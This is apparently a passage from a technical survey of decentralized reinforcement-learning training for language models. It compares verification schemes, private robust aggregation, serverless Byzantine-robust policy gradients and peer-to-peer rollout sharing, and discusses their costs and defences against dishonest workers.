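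The workers repeat 11% of the training in this example. With 20 checksums at each stage instead of ten, they would repeat less than 6%. The referee accepts the right result if at least one worker is honest, which is a much weaker condition than an honest majority. If all the workers are dishonest, the referee accepts a false result.

This works only if honest workers get identical results down to the last bit. Arun and colleagues' library for this, RepOps, fixes the order of additions, as REE does. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on a data-centre card and 374% longer on an older card with less memory. Since at least two workers must do every job, the total computing time is 3.3 to 9.5 times that of ordinary training. This version of RepOps handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics card, so it could not train the policies that open networks use.

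Verde's referee also needs the training data. In reinforcement learning, workers create much of that data as they train, so a replay would need their prompts, scoring program and random seeds, and would have to reproduce every sampled token. A worker that wanted to keep its prompts private could not take part.

The same method could check the trainer in the rollout design with less computation. If the trainer published the accepted rollouts and the weights before and after each step, a second machine could repeat its work. If computation were divided as in INTELLECT-2, repeating only the training would add 18% to the total, compared with 100% for repeating everything that update workers do. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no such check, and their trainer split the policy across many cards, which RepOps did not support.

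### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Besides the trainer and the validators, participants in INTELLECT-2 had to trust the organisers to run the service that assigned work and to choose the relay servers that passed on the weights. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers pass the weights to each other, but this would have revealed the workers' network addresses to possible attackers.

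The rollout design also exposes the data, because prompts and answers pass between the workers and the centre. This is harmless for public mathematics problems, but it would exclude the hospitals in Fan and colleagues' example. The update design keeps rollouts on the worker's machine, though Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) warn in *GISKARD* that gradient inversion can still recover training data from the update vectors.

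Keeping workers' vectors private weakens the defence against dishonest workers, because a robust rule has to compare the individual vectors that privacy methods are meant to hide. If each worker adds random noise to its own vector, the spread σ of the honest vectors grows, and vectors from dishonest workers become harder to distinguish from them. Touat and colleagues measured this on an image classifier with 24% of participants dishonest. Under one attack, accuracy was 10% when participants added the noise themselves and the server took the median, and 63% when noise added after the vectors were combined gave the same level of privacy.

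Adding the noise afterwards normally requires a trusted server, which Giskard replaces with committees of participants. Giskard finds the median by asking each worker whether their number is at or below a given value. Suppose there are nine workers: the seven honest ones from the earlier example, whose numbers run from 0.8 to 1.2, and two dishonest ones who always answer yes. The median is the smallest value that gets at least five yeses. A value of 0 gets two, so the median is above 0, and a value of 1 gets six, so the median is at most 1. If the search starts with a range of −2 to 2, ten questions narrow it to within 0.004.

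Each worker splits every answer into pieces that reveal nothing unless enough committee members combine them. The committees add up the pieces and pass the totals up a tree. The top committee adds noise and reveals only the final count. The committees verify that each hidden answer is a yes or a no, so a dishonest worker can change a count by at most one.

The method tolerates just under a quarter of participants being dishonest, compared with just under half for an ordinary median. Its main drawback is traffic. With 10% of participants dishonest, the busiest participant would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. These figures are for the median of a single number, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a language model would require far too much traffic for the method to be practical. Hiding individual updates also rules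 out Gauntlet's approach of scoring each one by its effect on the model.

### Removing the server

DecByzPG, the decentralized version of ByzPG, has no server to trust. In each round, the workers do the following:

1. They use a shared random seed to decide whether everyone samples a large or a small batch.
2. Each worker estimates the gradient and sends it to all the others.
3. Each worker applies a robust rule to the vectors it received and updates its own weights.
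4. The workers exchange their new weights several times and move them closer together. Each exchange at least halves the largest gap within a large group of honest workers.

The exchanges are necessary because a dishonest worker can send different vectors to different recipients, which would pull the honest workers' policies apart.

Removing the server lowers the dishonest share of workers that the method tolerates from under one half to under one quarter, and it increases the number of rollouts. Jordan and colleagues show that with a server (ByzPG) and a fixed dishonest share, each of K workers needs on the order of 1/(ε³√K) rollouts to bring the gradient's length below ε. Without a server (DecByzPG), each worker needs on the order of 1/ε⁴, and adding workers does not reduce this. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many rollouts in DecByzPG, compared with 8 times as many in ByzPG.

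The traffic would be heavy for a large policy. With 13 workers, each exchange involves 156 messages, each containing a full set of weights. At 30.5 GB per message, that is 4.8 TB. The number of exchanges grows only with the logarithm of the batch size and the number of workers, but even ten per round would move 48 TB. Jordan and colleagues tested the method only on simple control tasks.

Their proof also assumes that dishonest workers cannot alter their stored weights. The set of dishonest workers may change between rounds, and without this assumption a worker that turned honest would continue from corrupted weights. On an open network, however, machine owners can change what their machines store.

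### Networks of different models

In SAPO, the peer-to-peer method that Amico and colleagues tested, nodes share only text, so they don't need a server or to exchange weights. The nodes can run models of different sizes and designs, and Amico and colleagues point out that people could also write some of the answers.

Traffic is very low. Nodes in Blagoev and colleagues' *F-TIS* send eight bytes per token, four for the token and four for its log-probability. But each node needs more memory than a rollout worker because it also trains. Training a model with 500 million parameters, the size Amico and colleagues used, takes about 8 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

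The benefits of training models together are uneven when the models differ. Blagoev and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a larger one, then tested both on mathematics problems from another dataset. The smaller model scored 47%, compared with 41% after training alone, while the larger one fell from 57.5% to 54%.

Without a common model, a node loses most of the checks on where a rollout came from:

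| Check | One shared policy | A different model on each node |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of hidden states | Available | Lost |
| Token probabilities under the assigned model | Available | Lost |
| Repeating the token choices from a seed | Available | Lost |
| Assigned prompt | Available | Lost if nodes choose their own prompts |
| Length and format | Available | Available |
| Reward recomputation | Available | Available if the node has a trustworthy solution |
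| Review by a judge model | Available | Available |

A node could regain the lost checks by downloading the sender's weights after every update, but that would require the traffic that sharing text avoids. Starting all nodes from the same model helps only for a while because, as Blagoev and colleagues note, differences in rounding make the copies drift apart as they train.

Reward recomputation is vulnerable in SAPO because the sender supplies the question, its solution and the instructions for checking answers. A dishonest sender could attach a false solution, and the receiving node would reward wrong answers. Nodes can prevent this by accepting only questions whose solutions they already hold or can compute, as they can for arithmetic.
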